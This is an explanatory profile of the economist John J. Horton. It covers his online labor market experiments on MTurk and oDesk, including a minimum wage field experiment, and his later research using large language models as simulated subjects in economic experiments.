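# John J. Horton: career and research, from oDesk staff economist to MIT Sloan professor

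## Who is John Horton, and how did he come to study online work?

John J. Horton is an economist at MIT's Sloan School of Management. He studies labor markets and market design, the study of how a market's rules affect who trades with whom and on what terms. Labor economists know him mainly for experiments on websites where people hire remote workers, including a minimum wage experiment published in the *American Economic Review*. AI researchers more often know him for economic experiments that simulate people with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer written prompts. His website lists Expected Parrot, a company he co-founded in 2024, and a seat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic.

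Both lines of work raise the question of how much an economist can learn about other people from an experiment on convenient, unrepresentative subjects. Horton worked out his answer as a doctoral student by studying people who did small tasks for pennies on an Amazon website.

### From West Point to MIT

Horton graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 2001 with a degree in mathematics and a minor in computer science. He then served in the US Army until 2006, as a tank platoon leader and executive officer. From 2007 he was at Harvard, where he finished a PhD in public policy in 2011. His thesis was titled *Online Labor Markets*, according to his CV of about 2021. His committee included Lawrence Katz, Jeffrey Liebman and its chair, the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser, who has been a frequent co-author since.

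From 2011 to 2013, Horton was staff economist at oDesk, an online labor market, where he designed features and experiments. He was then an assistant professor of information systems at New York University's Stern School of Business from 2013 to 2019, and worked summers at Uber and Airbnb. MIT Sloan hired him as an assistant professor in 2019, promoted him to associate professor in 2020 and gave him tenure in 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of economists that issues working papers, made him a faculty research fellow in 2019 and a research associate in 2023.

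Horton is Chrysler Professor of Management at MIT Sloan. His website gives August 25, 2025 as the start date and lists his associate professorship as ending that year. MIT Sloan's faculty and executive education pages list him as Chrysler Associate Professor of Management, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy still listed him as an associate professor in 2026. Horton's dated entry is better evidence than the MIT pages, which may be out of date.

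### What an online labor market lets an economist see

An online labor market is a website where employers post remote jobs and workers bid for them. Typical jobs are programming, graphic design, data entry and clerical work. When Horton was a student, the larger sites included oDesk (later Upwork), Elance, Freelancer and Guru. The industry was small; in *Digitization and the Contract Labor Market*, Agrawal, Horton and colleagues (2015) cite an estimate that workers had earned about $700 million from it by 2009.

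The records kept by online labor markets attracted Horton. Official labor statistics generally cover a person, a job, a wage and the hours worked, all after the hire. An online market also records the job posting, every application with its wage bid, the employer's choice of whom to interview, and the hire and its terms. Horton made this point in a March 2017 talk; EAAMO's *Online Labor Markets I* (2017) contains notes from it. Many of the questions labor economists care about concern the stage before the hire. If an employer turns down every woman who applies, the evidence is in the applications, while a payroll file contains only the person who got the job.

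The records are also available quickly. When a blackout cut power to some 600 million people in India in July 2012, Horton pulled that day's oDesk figures the same evening. By his rough estimate, Indian workers would normally have supplied about 22% of the hours worked on the site, but they supplied about 17.5%. Their share of job applications did not visibly fall. He had no good explanation for that, though he wondered whether Indians who still had power were applying for more jobs while their competitors were offline.

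An online market also makes field experiments cheap. A field experiment randomly assigns a treatment to people during their normal activities, in this case hiring or looking for work. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is evidence of the treatment's effect, provided that people do not drop out of one group faster than the other.

Most of the experiments Horton ran as a student took place on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for very small paid tasks. He counts MTurk as an online labor market, but *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) explains how it differs from oDesk. An employer, or "requester", posts a task, such as tagging an image or transcribing an audio clip, at a fixed price per piece. Any qualified worker can start at once. The requester then approves the work and pays for it, or rejects it and pays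 nothing. Because workers don't bid or interview for tasks, MTurk is of little use for studying hiring, but it was close to ideal for recruiting experimental subjects.

### Three classic experiments, repeated online

To run an experiment over the internet, an economist had to recruit strangers, pay them securely, and prevent them from taking part twice or comparing notes. In *The online laboratory* (2011), Horton, David Rand (then also at Harvard) and Zeckhauser observed that the owners of online labor markets had already dealt with most of these problems for commercial reasons, since employers also don't want workers who hold several accounts or collude. Horton and his coauthors repeated three well-known experiments on MTurk to find out whether workers there behave like laboratory subjects.

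They began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. On MTurk, two cooperators got 70 cents each and two defectors got 30 cents each; a lone defector got $1 and the partner nothing. Thirty subjects at Harvard played for ten times as much. Of the 155 MTurk workers, 47% cooperated, compared with 37% at Harvard, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 74 workers who correctly answered five questions about the payoffs, the rate was 39%. Horton and colleagues call this close quantitative agreement, which is a little generous because the Harvard group had only 30 people. The margin of error on its 37% is roughly 17 percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a sizable difference.

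The next experiment tested priming, the idea that reading something irrelevant to a decision can change it. Before playing another prisoner's dilemma, 87 workers read a Bible passage about charity and 82 read a passage about three species of fish. The Bible passage had no significant effect on cooperation overall. It raised cooperation among workers who reported an experience that convinced them God exists, and may have lowered it among the others (p = 0.080). Horton and colleagues had predicted an effect only among believers, which counts in their favor. But earlier studies of religious priming had mixed results, so finding the effect here is weak evidence that these workers behave like ordinary subjects.

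The last problem came from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some subjects read the outcomes described as lives saved, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths. In the original study, 72% chose the certain program when they read about lives saved, and 22% did when they read about deaths. Among the 213 MTurk workers, the figures were 69% and 41%. In both studies, the majority chose the certain program in the first case and the risky one in the second, but the difference was 28 points among the MTurk workers, compared with 50 in the original.

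The paper also contains a field experiment in which the researchers acted as an ordinary employer. They paid workers 30 cents to answer some questions and transcribe a paragraph of Adam Smith, machine-translated into Tagalog to keep workers from using spell-checkers or web searches. They then offered each of the 302 workers a randomly chosen price to transcribe a second paragraph. As economic theory predicts, higher pay drew more workers: 48% accepted at 1 cent, 76% at 5 cents, 94% at 15 cents and 92% at 25 cents.

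Each study took less than 48 hours and cost less than $1 per subject on average. Horton and colleagues treat dropout as a serious problem, because people online can look at a treatment, dislike it and leave. In their own work, even small differences in download speed had caused uneven dropout across treatment groups. To address this, they gave every subject the same tedious, well-paid task first and withheld the fee from anyone who did not finish the whole study. Subjects who had already completed this task seldom quit. The journal, *Experimental Economics*, gave the article its prize for the best paper of 2011.

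### How to estimate the lowest wage someone will accept

In Horton's other widely read student paper, he and the computer scientist Lydia Chilton tried to measure the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will do a job. This is hard to observe, because someone who accepts $10 an hour might have accepted $6. Horton and Chilton cut the pay a little at a time and recorded when each worker quit.

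The job was clicking back and forth between two bars on a screen, in blocks of ten. After each block the screen displayed the pay for the next one, which was always lower, and the worker chose whether to go on. Total pay for *y* blocks followed the formula

P(y) = P̄ (1 − e^(−ky))

where P̄ is a ceiling that earnings approach but never reach (10 or 30 cents, depending on the group) and *k* is a constant chosen so that ten blocks earn half of it. A worker who treats time as the only cost will stop once the next block pays less than the time is worth. The reservation wage therefore lies between the hourly rate on the last block the worker accepted and the rate on the first one refused. Horton and Chilton took the average:

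reservation wage ≈ [p(y) + p(y+1)] / 2t

p(y) is the pay for block *y*, and *t* is the worker's average time per block. Suppose a worker under the 10-cent ceiling takes six seconds per block and stops after ten blocks. The tenth block paid about 0.36 cents and the eleventh would have paid about 0.33 cents, which works out to roughly $2.08 an hour.

Horton and Chilton pooled two experiments, with 92 and 198 participants, and estimated a median of $1.38 an hour. A quarter of the estimates were below $0.32 and a quarter above $2.88. They also calculated that a 1% rise in pay around the median would attract about 0.43% more workers.

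A reservation wage is supposed to be a trait of the worker, so the pay schedule should not affect it. But in the second experiment, which randomly assigned workers to the 10-cent or the 30-cent ceiling, the typical estimate (a geometric mean) was $0.71 an hour in the low-paid group and $1.56 in the high-paid one. Horton and Chilton's best explanation is that some people were "target earners", who work towards a set sum and focus less on the current rate. They have to click for longer when the pay is low, and under this method that persistence looks like a low reservation wage. As further evidence of targets, a third of the workers in the high-paid group stopped at a whole-cent total divisible by five, when about 22% would have done so by chance.

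The figure is also uncertain because it depends on the method. It is the median of the raw estimates, but the smooth curve that Horton and Chilton fitted to those estimates has its midpoint at about $1.08.

### Changes and levels

Horton argues in *The online laboratory* that whether to believe results from such an unusual group of people depends on the research question. Some research estimates a level, such as the infant mortality rate or the share of voters who support a candidate, and needs a representative sample. Other research estimates a change, such as the effect of a wage cut on output. An unrepresentative sample does much less damage there, because the first task is to establish the direction of the effect, and its exact size is often secondary.

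Horton worked on both wage studies, and both used MTurk. In the transcription study, more people accepted when the offer was higher, and in the clicking study, fewer people quit early under the 30-cent ceiling than under the 10-cent one. But the median reservation wage was $0.14 an hour in the transcription study, about a tenth of the $1.38 in the clicking study. The tasks and estimation methods differed, so neither figure can be taken as the reservation wage of MTurk workers in general. Neither figure shows what people actually earned there, either. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour.

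About seven years after the clicking study, Horton noticed that people on Twitter were nonetheless citing its $1.38 estimate in discussions of what to pay MTurk workers. In his post *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations*, he wrote that the estimate had been almost an afterthought, for a very unusual task and under strong assumptions, though he admitted that he and Chilton had put it in the abstract. He apologized to MTurk workers and invited them to cite his post as authority that $1.38 is "a silly number that shouldn't anchor wages".

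His argument about changes needs a further condition, as the priming experiment illustrates. If a Bible passage makes believers more cooperative and other people less so, the average effect can be positive or negative depending on how many believers are in the sample. An unrepresentative sample gives the right direction only when the treatment pushes most kinds of people the same way. Horton came close to making this point in a 2017 talk. He said that a result carries over to other settings if it identifies a mechanism that is likely to be general, and that an estimate of how labor demand responds to wages on MTurk would interest nobody because it holds only for MTurk.

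By then he had long since stopped using the site for research. In his July 2013 blog post *You Can Sometimes Trust Research Done on Mechanical Turk*, he largely agreed with a critic that changes in the marketplace had made it less useful for some kinds of study, but he objected to dismissing it entirely. His interest had moved to oDesk, where employers interviewed applicants and hired them for jobs that could last, much as they do offline. He had already analyzed the company's data as an outsider, and he took the staff job in 2011 because it would let him do more interesting work.

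## What did he learn from experiments on oDesk and similar markets?

According to EAAMO's notes on his March 2017 talk, Horton worked at oDesk mostly as a product manager, designing features to solve problems in the marketplace and checking whether they helped. He first sent around memos about features he thought were smart, but nobody answered. To get anything built, he had to design the features himself, interest designers and engineers in them, and push them into the product queue. He said the effort could be worthwhile, since a minimum wage experiment with such detailed data was "probably worth a year of research time". He suggested that graduate students look for a company that collects a lot of data but hasn't yet become bureaucratic, take on a product manager's role there, and not talk about their research plans on day one.

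He was still advising oDesk in September 2013, after moving to New York University (NYU), according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Online Labor Markets* (2013). He later spent the summer of 2015 at Uber and split the summer of 2016 between Uber and Airbnb. Horton's CV lists a paper on each company. He wrote the one on Uber's pricing with Jonathan Hall and Dan Knoepfle. He wrote the other, on whether Airbnb hosts bear the costs that their guests impose on neighbors, with Apostolos Filippas, with whom he has worked regularly since his NYU years.

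### The minimum wage experiment

Horton was already writing about minimum wages for online work in his first year at oDesk. In *Should Online Labor Markets Set a Minimum Wage?*, Horton (2011) pointed out that a platform that takes a percentage of earnings has no reason to want low wages, and that a minimum might even increase its revenue. He was less sure that a minimum would help workers. Data entry workers in the Philippines averaged about $3 an hour on oDesk. By his "eye-ball estimate", full-time work at that rate would put someone near the middle of the Philippine household income distribution. A minimum would raise pay for some of these workers and price others out of the market.

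*Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) reports an experiment in which a platform set minimum hourly wages. Of 159,656 hourly job openings, the platform randomly assigned 121,704 to have no minimum, as usual, 12,442 to have a minimum of $2 an hour, 12,705 to have one of $3 and 12,805 to have one of $4. If a worker bid below a job's minimum, a message told them to bid more, and the employer did not receive the application until they did. The message did not give the minimum, because Horton wanted to avoid a cluster of bids at exactly $2, $3 or $4. The platform told neither employers nor workers about the experiment.

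A $4 minimum makes no difference to an employer hiring a programmer at $25 an hour, so Horton also looked separately at two groups of low-paying jobs. One was administrative jobs such as data entry and customer service, where the median wage was close to $4. The other was jobs that a statistical model, trained on 100,000 earlier openings, predicted would pay $5 or less.

Across all jobs, hired workers' wages rose by nearly 10% under the $2 and $3 minimums and by 15% under the $4 minimum. In administrative jobs, they rose by about 15%, 25% and 40% under the $2, $3 and $4 minimums. Hiring fell much less. Employers filled about 35% of openings without a minimum, and the $4 minimum reduced that share by about 2 percentage points. Among jobs with low predicted wages, it reduced hiring by about 4 points, from 38%, although $4 was well above the median wage for those jobs.

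The larger change was in hours, which a count of how many people found work would not show. Workers who got a job logged roughly 5 to 10% fewer hours across all jobs, and over 25% fewer in the low-predicted-wage group under the $3 and $4 minimums.

### Why the hours fell

One reason is that employers hired different people. Economists call this labor-labor substitution: an employer facing higher wages switches to a different kind of worker, here a more productive one, instead of hiring fewer workers. Horton explains it with a simple model. Suppose a project needs *Y* units of work, and a worker who charges *w* an hour completes *y* units an hour. Then

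hours worked = Y / y

cost to the employer = wY / y

The employer chooses the applicant with the lowest *w/y*, the cost per unit of work, or hires nobody if even that applicant costs too much.

For example, an employer needs 100 records typed in. One applicant bids $2 an hour and types 10 records an hour, so the job would take 10 hours and cost $20. Another bids $4.50 and types 20 an hour, so it would take 5 hours and cost $22.50. The employer hires the slower, cheaper worker. With a $3 minimum wage, that worker would cost $30, so the employer hires the faster one instead. The employer still makes one hire, but at more than double the hourly wage and for half the hours.

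To test for this, Horton compared hired workers' average hourly wages on the platform before the experiment. In the low-paying jobs, workers hired under the $4 minimum had past wages about 15% higher than those hired without a minimum. If past wages are proportional to productivity, this substitution explains about half of the fall in hours. That is a strong assumption, since past wages may also reflect bargaining skill or the kind of jobs a worker took. Horton found the same pattern in total past earnings and in the hourly rates on workers' profiles, but those measures have similar weaknesses.

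Some of the rest may be employers cutting back their projects. The minimum is unlikely to have simply eliminated the longest jobs, because under the $3 minimum administrative hiring hardly changed while hours fell by about 20%. Horton doubts that higher pay made people work harder, citing a field experiment by Duncan Gilchrist, Michael Luca and Deepak Malhotra in a similar market, where higher pay alone had no discernible effect on productivity.

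Substitution explains only part of the rise in wages. Hired workers also earned more relative to their own profile rates, by as much as 25 percentage points in low-paying jobs under the $4 minimum. Some workers therefore got the kind of raise that supporters of minimum wages hope for.

Horton then checked whether he could have detected the substitution using only demographic data, which most minimum wage studies rely on. He used the worker's country, since average wages on the platform varied a lot between countries. Under the $4 minimum, the US share of hires in low-paying jobs rose from about 7% to 10%, and Bangladesh's fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 21%. The $2 and $3 minimums had no statistically significant effect on either share. Most productivity differences were apparently between people from the same country, which demographic data can't reveal.

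### A minimum for everyone

In the experiment, an employer subject to a minimum wage could switch to better workers because most other employers had no reason to. If everyone switched at once, they might bid up those workers' wages until switching no longer saved money. Horton could test this when the platform announced a $3 minimum for all hourly jobs, which it imposed about two and a half months later. That left no control group, so he compared the changes around each date with those at the same time a year earlier.

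The announcement of the minimum wage had little effect. Once it was in force, hired workers' wages rose by 10 to 15% and hours fell by about 6%. Employers still shifted towards workers with higher past wages, by about 5%.

For workers who had been bidding between $2 and $3, the minimum lowered an average application's chance of success by about 1 percentage point from 1.5%, a drop of more than half. In the March 2017 talk, Horton said that workers at the bottom of the market either left or became much less successful. His paper that June reports no evidence that they left, but he had followed them for only two weeks.

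Employers filled a larger share of openings after the change, but this isn't necessarily good news for a minimum wage, because they were also posting fewer low-paying jobs. Administrative work's share of all openings fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points in the longest comparison. The experiment could not have detected this drop because it assigned employers a minimum only after they had posted a job.

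In 2017 Horton called the evidence on postings "suggestive", since the mix of jobs on the platform fluctuates anyway. *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2025), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, is firmer. Its abstract reports a large reduction in postings of jobs where the minimum wage would probably have mattered. His description of the effect on hiring also changed, from "almost no reduction in hiring" in the 2017 talk and "some reduction" in that year's abstract to "fewer firms hired" in 2025. The main findings on wages, hours and substitution are the same, but someone who read only the early accounts could easily conclude that the minimum wage eliminated very few jobs.

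In the published article's online appendix, Horton also finds that total hours, counting unfilled jobs as zero hours, fell by 13 to 19% across all jobs, depending on the minimum wage, and by 18 to 37% in the low-predicted-wage group. The administrative results are harder to compare between versions because that group shrank from 39,618 openings in 2017 to 18,180 in 2025.

The appendix also addresses the objection that employers who received unusually high bids may have suspected a test or mistaken expensive applicants for good ones. Horton found no sign that employers reposted their jobs to get around the minimum, and new and experienced employers responded in much the same way. The most convincing evidence is that the shift to more productive workers was about as large after the platform-wide change, when everyone knew why bids had gone up and nobody could have taken the increase as a sign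 of quality.

Horton does not name the platform in the 2017 paper, but it was almost certainly oDesk. The company announced a new minimum rate in August 2014, and when Luke H (2023) asked on Upwork's forum whether there was a minimum wage, the answer was $3 an hour for hourly contracts. Horton doesn't date the experiment either, but he writes that the announcement came at the end of it, which suggests that it finished around the summer of 2014, about a year after he left the staff. It may have started while he was still there.

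### What about ordinary jobs?

The study attracted attention well before its publication in 2025. Horton's page for the article lists coverage in *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. Marginal Revolution's *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* emphasized that the effect was small on hiring but large on hours. The economist Jeffrey Clemens, whom DBx (2024) quotes in *quotation of the day 4618*, cites the experiment as evidence that minimum wages push employers towards more productive workers. However, he says it took place on Mechanical Turk, where workers don't bid for tasks, so the experiment could not have worked the same way there.

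Many studies find that small increases in the minimum wage eliminate few jobs, and economists disagree about why. Horton proposes labor-labor substitution only as one possible explanation in ordinary labor markets, meaning that the number of jobs stays about the same but different people get them. The experiment is good evidence that employers will do this when they can compare applicants' records, but it doesn't establish how often restaurants or shops do it.

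The result may well be different offline. The typical oDesk contract lasted about a week, and employers could choose among applicants from all over the world. A restaurant has to hire locally and may not want to replace its current staff. If the better workers in town all have jobs, a higher minimum wage can't bring many more of them into the applicant pool. Horton says the effects of a minimum depend on how readily more productive workers supply extra labor, and he calls for research on this in conventional markets.

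The $4 minimum was also unusually high, at about the median wage for administrative jobs on the platform. The experiment is weak evidence about places where one or two employers dominate hiring and can hold wages down, because many employers on oDesk competed for the same workers. In theory, a minimum wage can increase employment where employers have that power. Horton has since simulated a version of the experiment, with language models making the hiring decisions.

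### What employers know about workers

Horton's minimum wage experiment changed prices. He also ran experiments that changed the information employers had.

In one experiment, published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2017, the platform recommended workers to employers who had just posted a job, so that the employers could invite them to apply. Horton could not detect that recommended workers took jobs from others, which had been the worry. He thought the likely reason was that employers filled only about half of their openings, so a recommendation could lead to an additional hire rather than just change who got hired. He also worked on a feature that displayed similar workers on each worker's profile. The workers hated it because it advertised their competitors.

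With Moshe Barach, he tested what happens when employers can't see how much applicants used to earn. Normally an employer could see, for instance, that an applicant had worked 20 hours on a past job for $400, and work out the rate. For some employers, the platform hid the information needed for this calculation. Hiring rose slightly, although the company had feared that these employers might not hire anyone. They interviewed more applicants, seemed to ask them more about their productivity, and hired people with lower past wages. The workers they hired also seemed to negotiate better pay.

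This result is encouraging for laws that stop employers from asking about past pay, but it may not hold outside the experiment. On oDesk an employer could end a contract at any time, so hiring someone was partly a way of continuing to evaluate them. An employer who has to make a longer commitment might respond to missing information by not hiring. Workers might also change their bids if they knew that no employer could see their pay history, and a test on only some employers can't measure that change.

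Horton's *Economics of the Cold Start Problem in Talent Discovery* (2012) describes an even more basic problem for new workers, who need feedback to get hired but can't get it until somebody hires them. He cited an experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais, who hired 952 workers at random from 3,767 applicants for a 10-hour data entry job on oDesk. The novices she hired later got more work and earned more than the novices she had not hired. Horton called finding and revealing talent the most important applied problem in online labor markets.

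But feedback helps only if ratings distinguish good workers from bad ones. In "Reputation Inflation" (*Marketing Science*), Horton, Filippas and Joseph Golden studied how ratings in an online labor market drift upwards. In the minimum wage experiment, ratings in the group without a minimum were near the top of the scale, with employers giving workers an average of 4.55 stars out of five and workers giving employers 4.78. Horton said in 2017 that people are happy to criticize a toaster but reluctant to criticize a person, especially one who may complain or offer a refund to avoid a bad rating. Collecting ratings privately and publishing only the aggregate seemed to work better. He saw a fairness problem with that too, but did not want to give up on ratings.

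### Online work and global opportunity

When Horton worked at oDesk, he saw its effect on poorer countries as a large part of why it mattered. In an October 2011 article on the technology site GigaOm, the chief executive of Solvate, a rival that used only US workers, claimed that online labor markets were undermining American workers. Horton wrote in response that the critics were overlooking "one of the most important moral facts about these markets": they created relatively well-paid, meaningful work for people in developing countries. He reprinted the response on his blog in February 2012, when Solvate was shutting down. His own oDesk contractors at the time were in the US, Italy, Russia, Pakistan and the Philippines. As evidence that online work was changing lives, he pointed to comments on oDesk's Facebook page, though he admitted they were not a random sample.

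In his 2013 Oxford talk he discussed "virtual migration", the idea that people who can't move to a rich country could still work for employers there. By March 2017 he was disappointed. He said online labor markets were a decent business but trivial compared with the whole labor market, and that work seemed to be getting more geographically concentrated. He didn't blame the platforms for that. Hiring someone online was still "a bit of a pain", because the employer had to manage the person directly, across time zones and cultural differences, and the technology was not as good as being in the same place.

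## Why does he use language models as stand-ins for people, and how well does it work?

Horton's minimum wage experiment needed a platform willing to impose the minimums. In 2023 he proposed getting a rough first answer in minutes by describing the situation to an LLM and asking it to choose as a person would.

### Homo silicus

Economists already run thought experiments on *Homo economicus*, the imaginary rational decision-maker of economic theory. They give him a budget and preferences and work out mathematically what he would do. Horton calls an LLM used in the same way *Homo silicus*. The researcher writes the budget, preferences and situation into a prompt, and observes the model's answer instead of deducing it.

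Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a model's answers should resemble a person's because of the text it was trained on. In much of that text, people haggle, complain about prices or decide whether to take a job, like the buyer in the Book of Proverbs who runs down the goods and later brags about the bargain. The text also includes most published social science. Developers then train the models to follow instructions, so a model told to care only about its own payoff will usually act that way.

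The method is also flexible. An economist with an equation for how people split money between two players has to rewrite it to add a third, but with an LLM, only the prompt has to change. Horton and his co-authors therefore see simulation as closer to economic theory than to data collection. It is a quick way to find out which ideas deserve a real experiment.

Horton wrote the 2023 draft alone and tried the idea on four earlier studies, one of them his own, using versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The February 2026 version, written with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, reruns those studies on newer models and adds a fifth. Horton lists the paper as conditionally accepted at the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

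### A simulated minimum wage

In the hiring simulation, an LLM plays an employer who needs a dishwasher. One applicant has no experience and asks for $13 an hour. The other has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17. In half the runs, a $15 minimum wage raises any lower request to $15.

Suppose the experienced applicant asks for $17 an hour. Without a minimum wage, the experienced applicant costs $4 an hour more than the inexperienced one. With a minimum wage, the inexperienced applicant costs $15, so the difference is only $2. An employer who thinks a year's experience is worth $3 an hour would switch to the experienced applicant. Horton found this labor-labor substitution on the real platform.

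Horton and colleagues ran 24 versions of this choice on 43 models, five times each. The minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by an average of $1.31 an hour and the share of employers who chose the experienced applicant by about 8 percentage points. When the prompt added that the typical wage was $12, the effects were $1.98 and about 27 points. The effects had been $1.83 and 17 points with GPT-3 in 2023.

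The increase in pay is close to automatic, because the prompt told the employer to hire someone and the minimum wage ruled out paying less than $15. The shift towards experienced applicants is more informative, but it isn't a demanding test. When the experienced applicant asks for $14 or $15, the minimum makes both applicants cost the same, and almost any employer would then hire the experienced one.

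Because the employer had to fill the job, the design can't show whether a minimum wage reduces hiring. It also leaves out hours worked, where the original experiment found a larger effect. Horton's results had been public since 2017, so some of the models may have been trained on them. The simulation shows that LLMs can make this kind of trade-off in a sensible direction, which is all Horton and colleagues claim, but it adds very little to the evidence on minimum wages.

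### Making simulated subjects more like people

A harder test is whether simulated subjects match the choices of particular people. Horton and colleagues used games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In one kind, a player chooses between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, for example 400 for the stranger and 600 for herself, or 700 for the stranger and 300 for herself.

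LLMs given no description of a person were poor matches for the human players. Llama 3 tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to pick whichever option had the larger total payoff. The human players' choices were more mixed. But when the models were told to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, they nearly always chose accordingly.

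Horton and colleagues then looked for the mix of these three personas that came closest to the human choices in six games. For each model they chose weights, adding up to one, that minimized

(simulated share choosing "left" − human share choosing "left")²

summed over the games. The best mix for GPT-4o was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. The other three models needed no fairness persona at all.

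Finally, they tried the mixes on different games from the same 2002 paper, in which one player can either accept a division or let the other player decide. The average squared error fell by about half, from 0.182 for models without personas to 0.094 for the fitted mixes, but squaring exaggerates the improvement. The typical error in the predicted share of people choosing an option fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still too large to tell reliably whether 40% or 70% of people would accept an offer.

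### Predicting games nobody has played

In *General Social Agents* (2025), Manning and Horton extended this method and tested it on new games. They started from the "11–20 game", in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The simplest choice is 20, but a player who expects that will ask for 19, one who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. When the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein ran the game with 108 students, the most common requests were 17 and 18.

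GPT-4o, without extra instructions, chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 plays. Gao, Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern in several models in 2024, even after they added demographic descriptions and retrained the models on examples. Manning and Horton instead wrote ten prompts, most of which described how many steps ahead a person thinks, and fitted a mix of them to the students' choices. They then tested the mix on two variants of the game that they had not used for fitting. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the mix's choices were 84% closer to the human choices than plain GPT-4o's in one variant and 71% closer in the other.

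They also fitted some deliberately silly prompts. The fitted mix of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar and did hardly better than no prompt. Ten prompts of the form "you always pick 17" could match the students perfectly, but they failed on the variants because they gave the same answers whatever the rules. This is a good argument for testing on a different game, since testing on more students playing the original game would have missed the problem.

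Manning and Horton next used games that could not have been in any model's training data. In four new versions, played by 955 people recruited online, the fitted mix had 53 to 73% less error than plain GPT-4o. For a broader test, they generated 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some games, both players win the bonus if their numbers match, and in others they win it if the sum is even. They drew 1,500 games at random and, after exclusions, had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them.

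To compare two sets of predictions, they calculated

average of [log P₁(choice) − log P₂(choice)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two sets gave to what a person actually chose. Against plain GPT-4o the average was 0.43, which means that the fitted mix gave people's choices about 1.54 times as much probability (e^0.43). If GPT-4o gave a choice a 10% chance, for instance, the mix would typically give it about 15%. The mix also beat two standard theories of how people play games, by factors of 1.48 and 1.38.

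But the simulation beat a uniform guess, which treats every allowed number as equally likely, by only 1.22. The uniform guess therefore did better than plain GPT-4o and both theories. These games were hard to predict, with only about three people playing each one, and beating every rival is an achievement. Still, 1.22 is the best guide to the simulation's ability to predict people's choices, and it is modest. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

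### A system that runs its own experiments

If simulated subjects are cheap, the researcher's time becomes the main constraint. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), Manning, Zhu and Horton built a system that uses GPT-4 both to propose hypotheses and to play the subjects. Horton and the computer scientist David Parkes jointly advised Zhu, who was a Harvard physics student. Horton also supervised Manning's MIT thesis version of the paper, which has the same title.

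The user types in a situation, such as "two people bargaining over a mug". The system prompts GPT-4 to name the people involved, an outcome that might be interesting and its possible causes. For the mug, GPT-4 listed a buyer and a seller as the people, whether they make a deal as the outcome, and three possible causes: the buyer's budget, the seller's lowest acceptable price and the seller's attachment to the mug.

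The system builds a structural causal model, a diagram of causes and effects with an equation attached. The diagram determines the rest of the experiment. Each cause has to vary, so the system creates buyers with nine budgets and sellers with nine minimum prices and five levels of attachment, for a total of 405 combinations. For each one, two copies of GPT-4 take turns bargaining until another copy judges that the conversation is over or they have made 20 statements between them. The system then checks whether there was a deal and estimates the equation it specified before the experiment.

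Half the conversations ended in a deal. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, while each extra dollar on the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5 points and each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5 points. In a simulated job interview for a lawyer, passing the bar exam raised the chance of an offer by 75 points, while height and the interviewer's friendliness made no detectable difference.

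The results of a simulated bail hearing were less clear. Each previous conviction added about $522 to bail, but this effect was no longer significant when the equation included interactions between the causes. The introduction reports that remorse lowered bail, although the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

These findings are not surprising, and Manning and colleagues don't claim they are. They were more interested in whether GPT-4 could have given the same answers without the simulations, which took about five hours and cost over $1,000. GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, but its estimates were on average 13 times too large.

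An auction with three bidders gave the clearest comparison, because economic theory predicts a price close to the second-highest bidder's limit. The simulated prices differed from that prediction by about $11 (root mean squared error). When GPT-4 guessed the simulated prices directly, it was off by about $93. Its error fell to about $39 when it could use an equation estimated from the other auctions.

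So a simulation can bring out patterns that the same model gets wrong when asked directly. These patterns may not hold for people, because all the subjects were simulated. The auction results agree with theory and with research on real auctions, but the results for the mug and the bail hearing have no such check. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected the paper but invited a resubmission, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on economics and computation (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2026, *Automated social science*).

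### Objections and replies

One objection is that an LLM may just be repeating studies from its training data. Horton and colleagues reply that models without personas failed to match the Charness and Rabin results, which were almost certainly in that data. They also argue that memorizing is not always bad, because a student who has memorized what an equilibrium is can solve new games, while one who has memorized the answer to a single game will fail when the payoffs change. The 883,320 new games are better evidence against the objection than either argument, though they all involve picking numbers.

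Another problem is that a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the answer looks right. Horton's remedy is to publish the code and repeat each simulation with many different wordings. He and his co-authors did this with a question from a 1986 survey, in which 82% of respondents said it was unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Simulated subjects with left-wing views agreed, and libertarians were more tolerant. This pattern held in new stories about other goods, including some that GPT-4 wrote specifically to change the answers. It was weaker in translation. Across ten other languages, "liberal" subjects found price rises slightly fairer than "moderate" ones did, perhaps because the labels mean different things in different countries.

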